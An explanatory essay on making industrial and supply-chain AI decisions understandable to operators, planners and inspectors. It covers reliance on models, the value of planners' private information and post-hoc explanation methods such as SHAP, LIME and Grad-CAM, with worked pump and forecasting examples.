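# Explaining AI decisions to operators in industry and supply chains

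## Operators, industrial AI and what counts as an explanation

Factories, refineries, utilities and warehouses use machine-learning models, which find patterns in past data, to forecast breakdowns, inspect products, predict demand and assign work. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning their users cannot follow how they turn inputs into outputs, because the calculation is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. Explainable AI is the field that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. In industry, the explanation has to help employees who must act on the output, sometimes within minutes.

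A control-room operator in a petrochemical plant might see a warning that a pump will probably leave its normal range in the next five minutes, which may be the first sign of a failure. The warning gives no reason. If she stops the line and the warning is false, the plant loses production for nothing, but if she keeps the line running and the warning is true, she may face an unplanned shutdown or a damaged pump.

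*Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning* (Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind, built from the records of a pump at a petrochemical company in Qatar. Sensors logged vibration, temperature, flow, pressure and electrical current every minute. The software condensed the last hour or two into 25 statistics, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted the pump's condition 5, 15 or 30 minutes ahead. An "early warning" meant that some reading would climb into the top 5% of its historical range while staying below the engineering limit. For vibration that band ran from 1.65 to 5.00 mm/s, so a warning doesn't necessarily mean the pump is close to breaking down. In the five-minute test on one hour of history, the model identified 27 of 39 early-warning cases and raised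 18 false alarms in 119 normal ones. That means 27 of its 45 warnings were correct, so if the test resembles the operator's shift, a warning she receives has about a 60% chance of being genuine.

### The people who act on the output

In the debate over explanations, an "operator" is a person who runs, inspects, maintains or plans an industrial process and acts on a model's output. Official guidance often uses the word for the company that runs a plant. These workers' jobs differ a good deal in pace and in how serious a mistake would be.

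A control-room operator watches a live process and has minutes, sometimes less, to adjust it, shut part of it down or leave it alone. A quality inspector decides whether a part flagged by a camera system goes to the customer, to rework or to scrap, and may have only seconds because the line keeps moving. Passing a bad part can lead to a recall, and rejecting a good one wastes it.

Maintenance technicians usually have more time to decide whether to open a machine and what to replace, and missing a failure costs them far more than a false alarm. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (Dhande, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses illustrative figures of $25,000 for a missed failure, $5,000 for a planned repair and $500 for a false alarm. At those prices, an inspection is worthwhile once the chance of failure passes about 2.4%, so a sensible technician will open many healthy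 machines. The figures come from a company that works on causal AI, and the machine data are synthetic, but this imbalance in costs is familiar in maintenance.

A demand planner uses a sales forecast to order materials and set stock levels over weeks or months. A forecast error either ties up money in unsold goods or empties the shelves, and it may take weeks to show. A warehouse dispatcher assigns jobs, vehicles and people through the shift, and a bad assignment delays a truck or overloads a worker. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) surveys 39 published papers on scheduling, worker monitoring and feedback. It finds that conventional planning models treat people as standard resources with fixed work rates, and that workers almost never take part in the decisions that set their tasks.

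### Where AI sits in a plant

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Engineers commonly describe it with the Purdue model, which arranges systems in levels, from the devices touching the process up to the company's office networks. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the US and six other countries published joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance uses the Purdue levels to categorize established and potential uses of AI.

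| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Supplying data to train models or to identify large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers for a process, cell or line | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems and operators' screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
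| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, archives of process data | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Business IT | Language models and AI agents for workflow; joint analysis of plant and office data for performance and threats |

Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, and large language models, which often use data exported from the plant, at levels 4 and 5. The control-room operator works at level 2. The technician's maintenance forecast comes from level 3, and the demand planner's sales forecast comes from the business networks above it.

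In *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, Tan and Hoffmann (2026) draw on their experience as researchers at the automation company ABB to explain why a plant would need a black box to describe machines that engineers designed. A detailed physical simulation of every machine costs too much, whole production systems are too complex to simulate in real time, and plants are overhauled every few years without anyone updating the engineering data. A model that learns from sensor records avoids these problems, but no engineer wrote down the calculation it performs.

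### Models that advise and models that act

Some models only advise operators, such as the Honeywell control-room assistant that TotalEnergies has been trying at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas. It is being tested on a delayed coker, a unit that cracks heavy oil residue with heat. TotalEnergies (2025) reported that the assistant had forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the model for steam disturbances predicted pressure dips 10 to 18 minutes ahead, and operators had acted on at least two of its alerts. The refinery dropped another model, which predicted drum levels with 75% accuracy, because the moment to switch drums also depended on conditions the model did not cover. Honeywell launched the assistant as a product in March 2026,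 and *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant* (Payne, 2026) gives the company's average lead time across its pilots as five to ten minutes. These are the companies' own numbers, and neither TotalEnergies nor Control Global gives a count of false alarms, which an operator would want to know.

Other models change settings or update control logic under the supervision of a person who can approve, veto or interrupt the change. CISA distinguishes "passive" systems, whose recommendations can go through a plant's ordinary procedure for approving changes, from "active" systems, which directly influence control. It urges caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. CISA also suggests setting points at which a person must step in, triggered by a safety threshold or a separate sensor's reading.

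A model acts alone when nobody reviews the individual action. Tan and Hoffmann describe collaborative robots that work next to people. A learned model distinguishes ordinary contact from a dangerous collision, and the controller slows the robot and disengages it too quickly for anyone to approve the action first. Only the engineer who investigates afterwards can use an explanation of such an action, whereas an explanation of advice can still change what the operator does.

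### Transparency, explanation and readable models

Transparency is the availability of information about a system's purpose, data, accuracy, limits and outputs. If the pump operator knows that engineers trained the model on a single pump and that it misses about three early warnings in ten, she has some transparency but no explanation. An explanation is an account, given to a particular person, of why the model produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. For example, she might learn that the warning came mainly from an hour-long rise in temperature.

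Official definitions of explainability differ slightly. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US risk framework now under revision, uses transparency for what happened in the system, explainability for how the system reached a decision, and interpretability for why it did so and what the output means to the user. CISA uses explainability for why a system made a particular decision. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) acknowledges that the field uses its terms inconsistently and adopts "explainability" as the umbrella term. It defines explainability relative to "a given human audience", which matters in a plant because a chart that satisfies a data scientist may be useless to a maintenance technician.

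An explanation can be local, covering one output, or global, covering the model's general behaviour, and confusing the two can mislead. Alghtus and colleagues gave a global explanation when they ranked the inputs that mattered most to their one-hour pump model across all its predictions. Variability in the flow rate ranked first, followed by the trend in temperature. An operator who reads that ranking beside a live warning may check the flow when something else caused the warning.

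A readable model needs no separate account, because a person can follow the calculation itself. The research literature calls such models inherently interpretable. One of the models that Dhande and colleagues tested was a decision tree at most five levels deep. They illustrate its form with a rule that predicts failure if the machine is less than 8.6 degrees warmer than the surrounding air and turns at under 1,380 revolutions per minute. A technician can check such a rule against the machine. A random forest consists of trees too, but with a hundred or more of them voting, nobody can follow the result as a whole. (Alghtus and colleagues call their random-forest method "interpretable" all the same, on the strength of its simple inputs and labels.)

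If people cannot interpret a model directly, a separate method can compute a post-hoc explanation, such as a score for each input or a small change to the inputs that would have prevented the warning. Because this explanation comes from a separate calculation, it can misrepresent what the model computed. Faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation matches the model's computation.

### Why a model is opaque, and to whom

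*Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the same model can be opaque to its user and clear to its maker. Its examples are about credit and privacy, but the point also applies to an industrial plant, where the obstacle to understanding may be secrecy, lack of training or complexity. Jenna Burrell distinguished these sources of opacity in a 2016 paper, and *Data over dialogue* (2025) restates them.

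A vendor may choose to withhold the training data, the algorithm or the test results of a pump model that its own engineers understand well. A contract could require the vendor to disclose them.

An explanation can be hard to understand because the user lacks training. For example, a five-level decision tree is plain enough once someone has learned to read one, but baffling until then. A training course solves this problem better than any change to the model.

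Complexity is a harder problem because a neural network may combine thousands of numbers in ways that match no concept an engineer uses, leaving even an expert with full access and training unable to explain the result. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds a case between lack of training and complexity, in which a competent person could in principle understand each part of a model, but the model has too many connections for anyone to feasibly examine the whole. Müller goes further and argues that some opacity is "deep", meaning that no expert could remove it with any amount of effort.

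In practice, these obstacles to understanding occur together, and removing one does not remove the others. The operator with the pump warning may lack training in statistics, use a product whose vendor discloses little, and rely on a model that even the vendor's engineers cannot follow.

### Following and overruling a model

Plant operators sometimes follow a model when it is wrong (overreliance) and sometimes overrule it when it is right (underreliance). CISA warns that people who rely on AI may miss whatever the AI misses and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Tan and Hoffmann, again drawing on experience without survey data, say that plant operators and technicians will turn a system off the first time it produces a false output they cannot explain.

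To tell whether an explanation reduces either error, researchers need a measure of good decisions, and plain accuracy is a poor one when failures are rare. In the synthetic test set that Dhande and colleagues used, 66 of 2,000 machines failed. A model that always predicts "no failure" is right 96.7% of the time and catches nothing. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging two rates, the share of real problems caught and the share of normal cases cleared:

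balanced accuracy = ½ × (problems caught ÷ all problems + normal cases cleared ÷ all normal cases)

The always-"no failure" model scores ½ × (0 + 1), or 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

In the pump test, the model gave 158 outputs, of which 128 were right and 30 were wrong (12 missed early warnings and 18 false alarms). Three hypothetical operators might respond to those outputs in different ways.

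| Operator | Early warnings caught, of 39 | Normal cases cleared, of 119 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every output | 27 | 101 | 81.0% | 77.1% |
| Dismisses 20 warnings, 12 of them false and 8 genuine | 19 | 113 | 83.5% | 71.8% |
| Treats every case as normal | 0 | 119 | 75.3% | 50.0% |

The operator who follows every output overrelies in all 30 cases where the model is wrong. The operator who dismisses 20 warnings overrelies in only 18 cases, but she underrelies in the 8 cases where the warning she dismissed was genuine. Her plain accuracy is higher than the first operator's and her balanced accuracy is lower, so whether her scepticism looks skilful depends on which measure is used.

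Balanced accuracy is also limited because it gives the two rates equal weight, which a plant seldom does. If each early warning stood for a real failure, then at the prices Dhande and colleagues assumed, her 12 avoided false alarms would save $6,000, but her 8 extra misses would cost $160,000.

### Four positions

Some people hold that a plant owes reasons to everyone who answers for a decision, in a form each of them can use. Others would keep the black-box model for its performance and add post-hoc explanations for the people who work with it. Advocates of readable models would instead use a model whose calculation people can follow. A fourth group relies on testing, monitoring and safeguards that work independently of the model, such as an automatic shutdown, whether or not anyone can explain the output.

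## The case for giving reasons to everyone who answers for a decision

A purchasing manager who drops a supplier normally has to explain why to the supplier and to her own boss. Some people think this duty still applies when a model makes or influences the choice. They believe a company owes reasons to anyone who must act on a model's output, answer for it later or live with the result.

It is unfair to make a planner answer for an order if she had no way to judge the forecast behind it, and companies sometimes blame the nearest employee for a system's error. There is also a practical argument for giving reasons. Employees know things that are missing from the model's data, but they can account for them properly only if they know what the model has already counted. Researchers have tested this practical claim with planners, merchants and warehouse workers.

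### Who asks, and what answer would serve

Different people along a supply chain need different reasons. The cases and figures in this table are illustrative.

| Person | Decision | Question | An answer that would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand planner | How much to order, given a forecast of 1,200 units | What does this number already include? | 1,000 units of ordinary demand and 200 for the promotion; nothing for the new customer |
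| Warehouse worker | Whether to follow a packing instruction or query a task | Why this box? Why so many items for me? | The items fit if the long one goes in first; the software divides work by walking distance, and your share today is average |
| Supplier | Whether to contest a low score or a lost contract | What counted against us, and what would have changed the result? | 9 of your last 60 deliveries came late; with 4 or fewer you would have kept the contract |
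| Customer | What to do about an order on hold | Is this a mistake, and how do I release the order? | The delivery address differs from the one on your account; confirm it and the order ships today |
| Auditor | Whether the company controls its model | Did the model work as the company describes, and who overrode it? | Records of model versions, inputs, outputs and overrides, with the reason for each override |
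| Insurer | Whether to cover the operation, and at what price | When does the model fail, and what limits the loss? | Error rates under different conditions, and the fallback when the model is wrong |
| Accident investigator | What caused the accident | What did the model put out, and what did the operator see? | Time-stamped inputs, outputs and screens, and a copy of the model to rerun |

Some of these answers explain a single output, and others simply provide transparency. The insurer doesn't need a reason for any individual forecast if she has good error rates.

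The warehouse worker's questions are partly about fairness. Olin Business School (2021) describes a 15-day randomized experiment with 50 Alibaba warehouse workers that compared tasks assigned by an algorithm with tasks assigned by a person. A worker might feel wronged because his list looks too long or because he suspects favouritism, and he could check both suspicions if he knew how the software divides the work. Tan and Hoffmann add that workers and works councils fear surveillance and replacement, so he may also want to know what the system records about him. Pereira and colleagues propose systems that explain a task and then take the worker's feedback into account. The fairness argument seems to me to require both, since a reason is of little use to someone who cannot respond to it.

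The supplier and the customer cannot see the company's data, but a specific reason lets them correct errors in it. A supplier who learns that it lost the contract because of late deliveries can reply that the buyer's own loading dock was closed on three of the days it was late.

Auditors, insurers and investigators review a decision after it is made, so they depend on the records the company kept. Sroginis (2021), in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, studied a large UK retailer whose planners forecast 6 to 34 weeks ahead. She could easily extract only the final one-week-ahead forecasts for the past six months. The system's original forecasts were unavailable, so she had to reconstruct them before she could judge the planners' changes. The planners' reasons were recorded mostly as keywords such as "Xmas" and "Promo Correct". An auditor asking why this company had over-ordered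 would have learned little from these records about the model or the planners.

### The private-information argument

Private information is what a person knows that isn't in the model's data, such as a large order that a customer mentioned by phone. It improves a decision only if the person can tell where to apply it.

Suppose the planner's screen shows only a forecast of 1,200 units. The forecast includes 1,000 units of ordinary demand and 200 for a promotion. The planner also expects the promotion to sell 200 extra units, so she adds them and orders 1,400. She is right about the promotion, but her order is 200 units too high because the forecast already included it.

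Being more careful would not help her, because she cannot tell whether the forecast of 1,200 already includes the promotion. If the model had left it out, 1,400 would be the right order, and keeping the forecast would leave her 200 units short. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, she might order 1,300 and be 100 units off either way. A line on the screen reading "includes 200 for promotion" would remove the error.

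Planners meet both kinds of forecast. Sroginis gives the example of two systems from the software company SAP, one that supplies a plain baseline and one that includes promotions. Her retailer had moved from a simple method to the system that includes promotions, and a planner could easily keep an old habit after such a change.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information, receives an AI recommendation and may combine the two badly. One mistake it covers is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. The planner makes this mistake when she adds the promotion again.

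*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) asks which of a model's inputs the software should show to a person. Let X be the quantity she wants to estimate, I what the software shows her and H what she knows privately. If the cost of an error grows with its square, her best estimate is the average value of X given everything she knows, and

E[(X − E[X | I, H])²] ≤ E[(X − E[X | I])²]

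The left side is her expected squared error with private information, and the right side is the error without it. Private information therefore never makes an ideal reasoner worse off on average, so the designer's worst case is a person who has none. A display that is best for that person also gives the best worst-case result across everything employees might know. In the promotion example, the planner's expected squared error falls from 10,000 to zero once she knows which case she is in, ignoring ordinary randomness in sales.

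*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tests the hypothesis that people, unlike ideal reasoners, average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know anything useful. Suppose a planner always gives each prediction half the weight. For one product the model predicts 1,200, but she knows of an extra order for 300 and predicts 1,500. She settles on 1,350, which includes only half of the extra order. For another product the model also predicts 1,200, and she has only a hunch that sales will be 900. She settles on 1,050, which gives her hunch far too much influence.

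In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%. In a third, steering them away from averaging and towards using only their private information when departing from the algorithm reduced it by 34%.

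This is good evidence for the private-information argument, but the remedy was modest. Participants in the second experiment learned which inputs the algorithm used but not how it combined them. A planner may therefore need a list of inputs more than an explanation of the model's calculation. In the opinion piece *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, van Hove (2024) goes further and asks that planners see which factors drive each machine-learning forecast throughout their work on it. Such a display would show the planner the 200 units as well as the word "promotion".

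People may still adjust a forecast after being told what it includes. Sroginis ran an experiment similar to the promotion example, in which 88 students adjusted sales forecasts for an upcoming promotion. They knew that promotions raised sales by 50% on average. Some received a baseline forecast that left out the promotion, others received one that already included it, and she told everyone which kind they had. They also read remarks from imaginary colleagues, many of which were worthless as evidence.

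The students with a plain baseline added 16% on average in one group and 29% in another, which was too little but still improved accuracy by 31% and 47%. Those whose forecasts already included the promotion added only 1.4% and 2.9% on average, so they did not add the promotion's whole effect again. But they changed 70% and 83% of the forecasts, and accuracy fell by 25% in one group and 8% in the other, though the smaller loss could be chance. Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes (2023), in *Use of contextual and model-based information in adjusting promotional forecasts*, conclude that people with the fuller forecasts misread the extra information and over-adjusted. Every student was told what the forecast contained, so the experiment cannot show how much worse they would have done otherwise.

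### What happens when people change the output

Company records show mixed results from planners' adjustments to forecasts. For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies, one of them a retailer, interviewed forecasters and sat in on review meetings. On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their statistical forecasts. At the three non-retail companies, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points.

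Large changes tended to help, probably because people make them only when they have a solid reason. Small changes achieved little. Downward changes did much better than upward ones, more than a third of which went in the wrong direction. If the three companies had allowed only downward changes, the improvement would have exceeded 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the poor results of upward changes mainly to optimism, which a breakdown of the forecast would not necessarily cure.

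When the retailer's forecasters adjusted forecasts upward, the average error rose from 32% to 65%, but they were often estimating the stock needed to cover all but extreme demand, not expected sales. They might change a forecast of 500 to 550 and still call the result a "forecast", so another manager could have mistaken it for expected sales. A planner needs to know what quantity a number represents before she asks what it includes.

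The employees' own reasons were also hard to find. In a separate survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. If a company owes people reasons for its decisions, those should include the reasons for its employees' adjustments.

A more recent paper, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), is less encouraging. It pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. There was little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. This is probably the most serious evidence against the practical argument, because it suggests that many planners have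 less to add than they believe.

Merchants at a US car-parts retailer could improve on an algorithm's choices, but only for some products. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a 12-month randomized trial by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, covering more than 30,000 products. The algorithm flagged slow sellers for removal from stores, and the merchants rejected more than half of its choices. The retailer followed these overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

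Following the merchants' overrides reduced the stores' profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for parts new to the market. New parts have no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, while merchants hear about early demand from suppliers. Mature and declining parts made up most of the range, so the losses on them outweighed the gains on new parts.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele ran another field experiment at a spare-parts chain, with 24 merchants and 17,476 products. This time, merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, and the algorithm calculated the rest. According to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, the merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. Only 521 of the products were in their growth stage, so new products alone probably do not account for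 the gain.

The two trials differed in more than where in the process merchants stepped in, so they do not prove that changing an input works better than overriding a decision. But the later result fits the private-information argument well. A merchant who knows that demand will rise can adjust the forecast without also having to work out which stores should carry the part. The second trial also showed that forecasts can improve without raising profits, which is a reason for caution about studies that measure only accuracy.

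Packers have a different sort of private information, because they can see and handle the items. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that Alibaba's packers departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes a packer had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times the instruction was too awkward to follow exactly, or the packer preferred not to follow it. Overall, the departures increased packing time.

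Sun and colleagues then built an algorithm that predicted when packers would switch to a larger box and changed the instruction in advance. In a large randomized trial, the switching rate for the packages it targeted fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and their average packing time fell by 4.5%. Alibaba achieved this by learning from its workers' behaviour, without giving them reasons. A packer with only a few seconds to spare may benefit more from a better instruction than from an explanation of a poor one.

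People can also add value by reading the same data better. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants improved on a language model's stock orders. They often intervened just after demand jumped, and for a blazer they ordered less than the model in summer and more as autumn approached. Less usefully, store managers in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) tended to delay orders the system recommended and rush into orders it did not.

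These field trials support the premise that employees sometimes know better, especially about new products and awkward packages. The researchers changed who had the final say or what the instruction was, but not how much employees knew about the model, so the trials do not test whether reasons help employees recognise when they know better. The online experiment on naming inputs is more direct evidence, but its participants were not planners with their own stock at stake.

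### Secrecy, gaming and cost

A software vendor may fear that explanations will help a competitor copy its product, and a buyer may not want suppliers to know how it chooses between them. But most of the answers in the table reveal very little. A planner can learn that a forecast includes 200 units for a promotion without learning how the model arrived at 200. An auditor who needs more can sign a confidentiality agreement.

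This reply has limits, because the list of inputs can be sensitive, for instance if a supplier's score depends on a rival's prices. A company that licenses a model also may not have the answers its planners need, so it would have to ask for them in the contract.

Suppliers may also game a score once they know what goes into it. If a buyer scores them on deliveries made by the promised date, a supplier can raise its score by promising later dates. Keeping the scoring method secret would hide this weakness without fixing it. The buyer could instead measure deliveries against the date it asked for, so a supplier would have to deliver sooner to raise its score.

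The principle is harder to apply to fraud checks, because a customer who learns exactly why the company held an order may be a thief looking for a way around the check. The company can tell the customer how to get the order released and give the full reason to an employee who reviews the order. That seems a sensible compromise, but honest customers then get less explanation than they should under the principle.

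The number of decisions also limits how many explanations people can read. The retailer that Fildes and Goodwin studied had four forecasters and more than 26,000 forecasts a week, or about 6,500 each. At one minute per explanation, each forecaster would spend about 108 hours a week reading. They changed about 8% of the forecasts, and reading explanations for those alone would take each of them nearly nine hours a week.

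Giving reasons need not require that much reading. A company can write one standing description of what the model counts, store the details of each decision in case someone asks, and show a full explanation only when the stakes are high or a planner wants to make a change. But people will not always know to ask. A forecast of 1,200 units looks ordinary to a planner who is about to add the promotion again, so the screen has to show her beforehand that the forecast already includes 200 units for it.

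## The case for adding explanations to black-box models

Software that adds a promotion's effect to a baseline forecast can easily show a planner "includes 200 for promotion". If a neural network instead produces a forecast of 1,200 units in one step, the 200 appears nowhere in its calculation, and someone has to work it out separately. Much of the explainable-AI field and some industrial suppliers recommend that a company keep the most accurate model it can get and add a post-hoc explanation to each output an employee has to act on.

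The main argument is accuracy. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) observes that on large modern datasets the most accurate models are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. A plant that gave up such a model for a simpler one might miss more failures or raise more false alarms. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues that an explanation method should work with any model. A company can then compare several models, or replace one, and still get the same kind of explanation.

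Explanations can also expose a model that gets the right answers for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of posts outside its training data. Their explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy test did not reveal the problem because the test posts had the same pattern. An inspection camera could make the same kind of error if all the defective castings in its training photographs lay on the same tray.

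Siemens' *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023) is based on interviews with 36 experts and decision-makers, 21 of them from Siemens. Developers valued explanations for debugging and testing, although several data scientists preferred to look only at performance figures. Siemens sells software for running industrial AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

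### Dividing a prediction among its inputs: SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, produces a feature attribution, which scores how much each input moved the model's output up or down. It calculates these scores with a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. The players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for some baseline.

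Suppose a model puts a pump's risk of failure at 0.10 when readings are normal, 0.30 when only vibration is high, 0.20 when only temperature is high, and 0.70 when both are high. Both are now high, so the method has to divide a rise of 0.60 between them. Vibration's share depends on whether it rises before or after temperature, so the method calculates the share for each order and averages the two.

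| Order | Credit to vibration | Credit to temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration rises first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Temperature rises first | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The two averages add up to 0.60. For n inputs, the credit to input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a group of inputs already moved from their baseline to their actual values, v(S) is the model's output at that point, and the sum runs over every group that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which the inputs in S come before i and the rest come after. In the pump example, each fraction is one half.

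Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only method whose scores add up in this way and meet three conditions. The scores must account for the whole output, and an absent input must score zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other inputs, its score must not fall.

The theorem doesn't specify what v should be, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, and the choice of v affects the scores. The usual definition starts from the model's average output, not from a healthy pump. If an analyst started from an already vibrating pump, the risk would begin at 0.30, and temperature would get credit for the whole 0.40 rise.

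The scores also don't show how the inputs work together. High vibration alone adds 0.20 and high temperature alone adds 0.10. The other 0.30 appears only when both are high, and SHAP splits it equally between them. An operator can't tell from the resulting bars of 0.35 and 0.25 that the combination is the main danger.

SHAP scores usually appear on screen as one bar per input, coloured by whether the input raised or lowered the model's output. *ASTRO* (2026), which describes a system for detecting anomalies in industrial plants, includes such a chart for a confirmed attack. The largest scores belong to the level sensors that the attacker targeted and the pumps connected to them, so an operator would know which part of the plant to check first.

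Negative scores in an explanation are easy to misread. In *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026), a study of dairy-processing machines, two acceleration readings had small negative scores for one record. This means that they moved that prediction towards "normal" relative to the model's average output, not that they made the model less accurate. The model classified all 258 test records correctly, but only because the researchers had defined the right answer by a threshold on one of the model's own inputs, which therefore dominated the decision. An engineer who sees one input dominate an explanation should check how the data were labelled.

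An exact calculation requires the model's output for every combination of inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. The two-input example has four, while the Qatari pump model, with 25 statistics as inputs, has about 33.6 million. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced a shortcut for models made of decision trees. It tracks the share of combinations that reaches each end point of a tree, which gives exact values without the exponential growth in computing time. The Qatari model is a random forest, so its operator could have an explanation well within the five minutes' warning. For other kinds of model, the software often estimates the scores from a sample of combinations, which can take minutes if the model is slow to run.

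SHAP suits tables of sensor readings, in which every column means something to an engineer, but raw time series are harder to explain. Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*, trained a model to check crimped wire connections from the force of the press, measured at 500 points during each stroke. It distinguished good connections from ones with missing strands or trapped insulation with 95.9% accuracy. In a standard SHAP chart, the nine highest-scoring points scored only 0.01 to 0.02 each, while the other 491 together scored 0.66. Operators cannot act on a score for a single point, so Hofmann and colleagues mapped the scores onto features of the force curve that operators already recognise, since conventional crimp monitors show which section of the curve went outside its limits. *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning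 Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) breaks the signal into meaningful components before applying SHAP, and uses the scores to improve the model during development.

### Imitating the model near one case: LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, imitates the black box with a simple model that only has to be right near one case. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the current inputs and runs the black-box model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and gives the most weight to the copies closest to the real case. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

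L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black-box model, π is the weighting by closeness, L measures how badly g matches f on the altered copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The penalty keeps the explanation short enough to read.

For the pump, suppose LIME finds that near the current readings each extra mm/s of vibration adds 0.08 to the risk and each extra degree adds 0.02. The operator would see those two weights. They describe the effect of small changes from the pump's present state, whereas the SHAP scores compare it with a normal pump. If she is deciding whether to let the temperature rise by two degrees, the LIME weights are more useful because they give an added risk of about 0.04.

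The time needed for an explanation depends on how many copies the software makes and how long the model takes to process each one. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes. Computers have become much faster since, but explaining a slow model still takes longer.

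LIME works on tables and text, and on images if the software greys out patches instead of altering numbers. If the model's output is strongly nonlinear even close to the current case, no weighted sum will match it well. The software can measure the mismatch on the altered copies it makes, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing that figure to the user. A maintenance technician could then disregard an explanation that fits badly.

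### Heatmaps for images

A photograph of a casting has no named columns to rank, so an explanation for a quality inspector has to show where in the photograph the evidence is. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used method for doing this with convolutional neural networks, the usual kind of network for images. Near the end of its calculation, such a network reduces the photograph to a stack of coarse grids, each with high values wherever the network found a certain pattern, such as an edge or a texture.

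Grad-CAM first works out how much the score for "defective" would change if the values in a grid rose slightly, and it averages this over the grid to get a weight. It then adds the grids together using those weights and sets negative totals to zero, because they count against the verdict:

heat = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ), where αₖ is the average of ∂y ÷ ∂Aᵏ over grid k

Aᵏ is the k-th grid and y is the score for "defective". The software stretches the result over the photograph, and warm colours show the inspector which area counted most towards the verdict.

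In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used as examples, the heatmaps had grids of 14 × 14 cells. If a 140 mm casting filled the picture, each cell would cover a 10 mm square, which is fine enough to show an inspector which corner of the part to check but too coarse to outline a hairline crack.

The calculation needs one ordinary run of the network and part of a backward pass through it, so it is fast enough for an inspector who has only seconds per part. It also leaves the network unchanged. An earlier method called CAM required engineers to rebuild and retrain the network, which raised the classification error on a standard image test from 30.4% to 33.4%. Supporters of post-hoc explanation want to avoid that kind of loss of accuracy.

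Other methods produce similar pictures. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and reruns the model, which is slower but easy to understand. Saliency maps score individual pixels and show finer detail, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that some pixel-level methods give almost the same picture whichever verdict they are used to explain.

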